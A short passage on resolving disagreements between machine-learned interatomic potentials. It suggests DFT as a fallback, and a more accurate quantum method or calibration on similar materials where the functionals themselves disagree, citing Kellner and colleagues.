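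Running DFT is a reasonable fallback when potentials trained to reproduce the same functional disagree. If the functionals themselves disagree, ordinary DFT would return one of the disputed answers, and Kellner and colleagues suggest using a more accurate quantum method or calibrating on similar materials.
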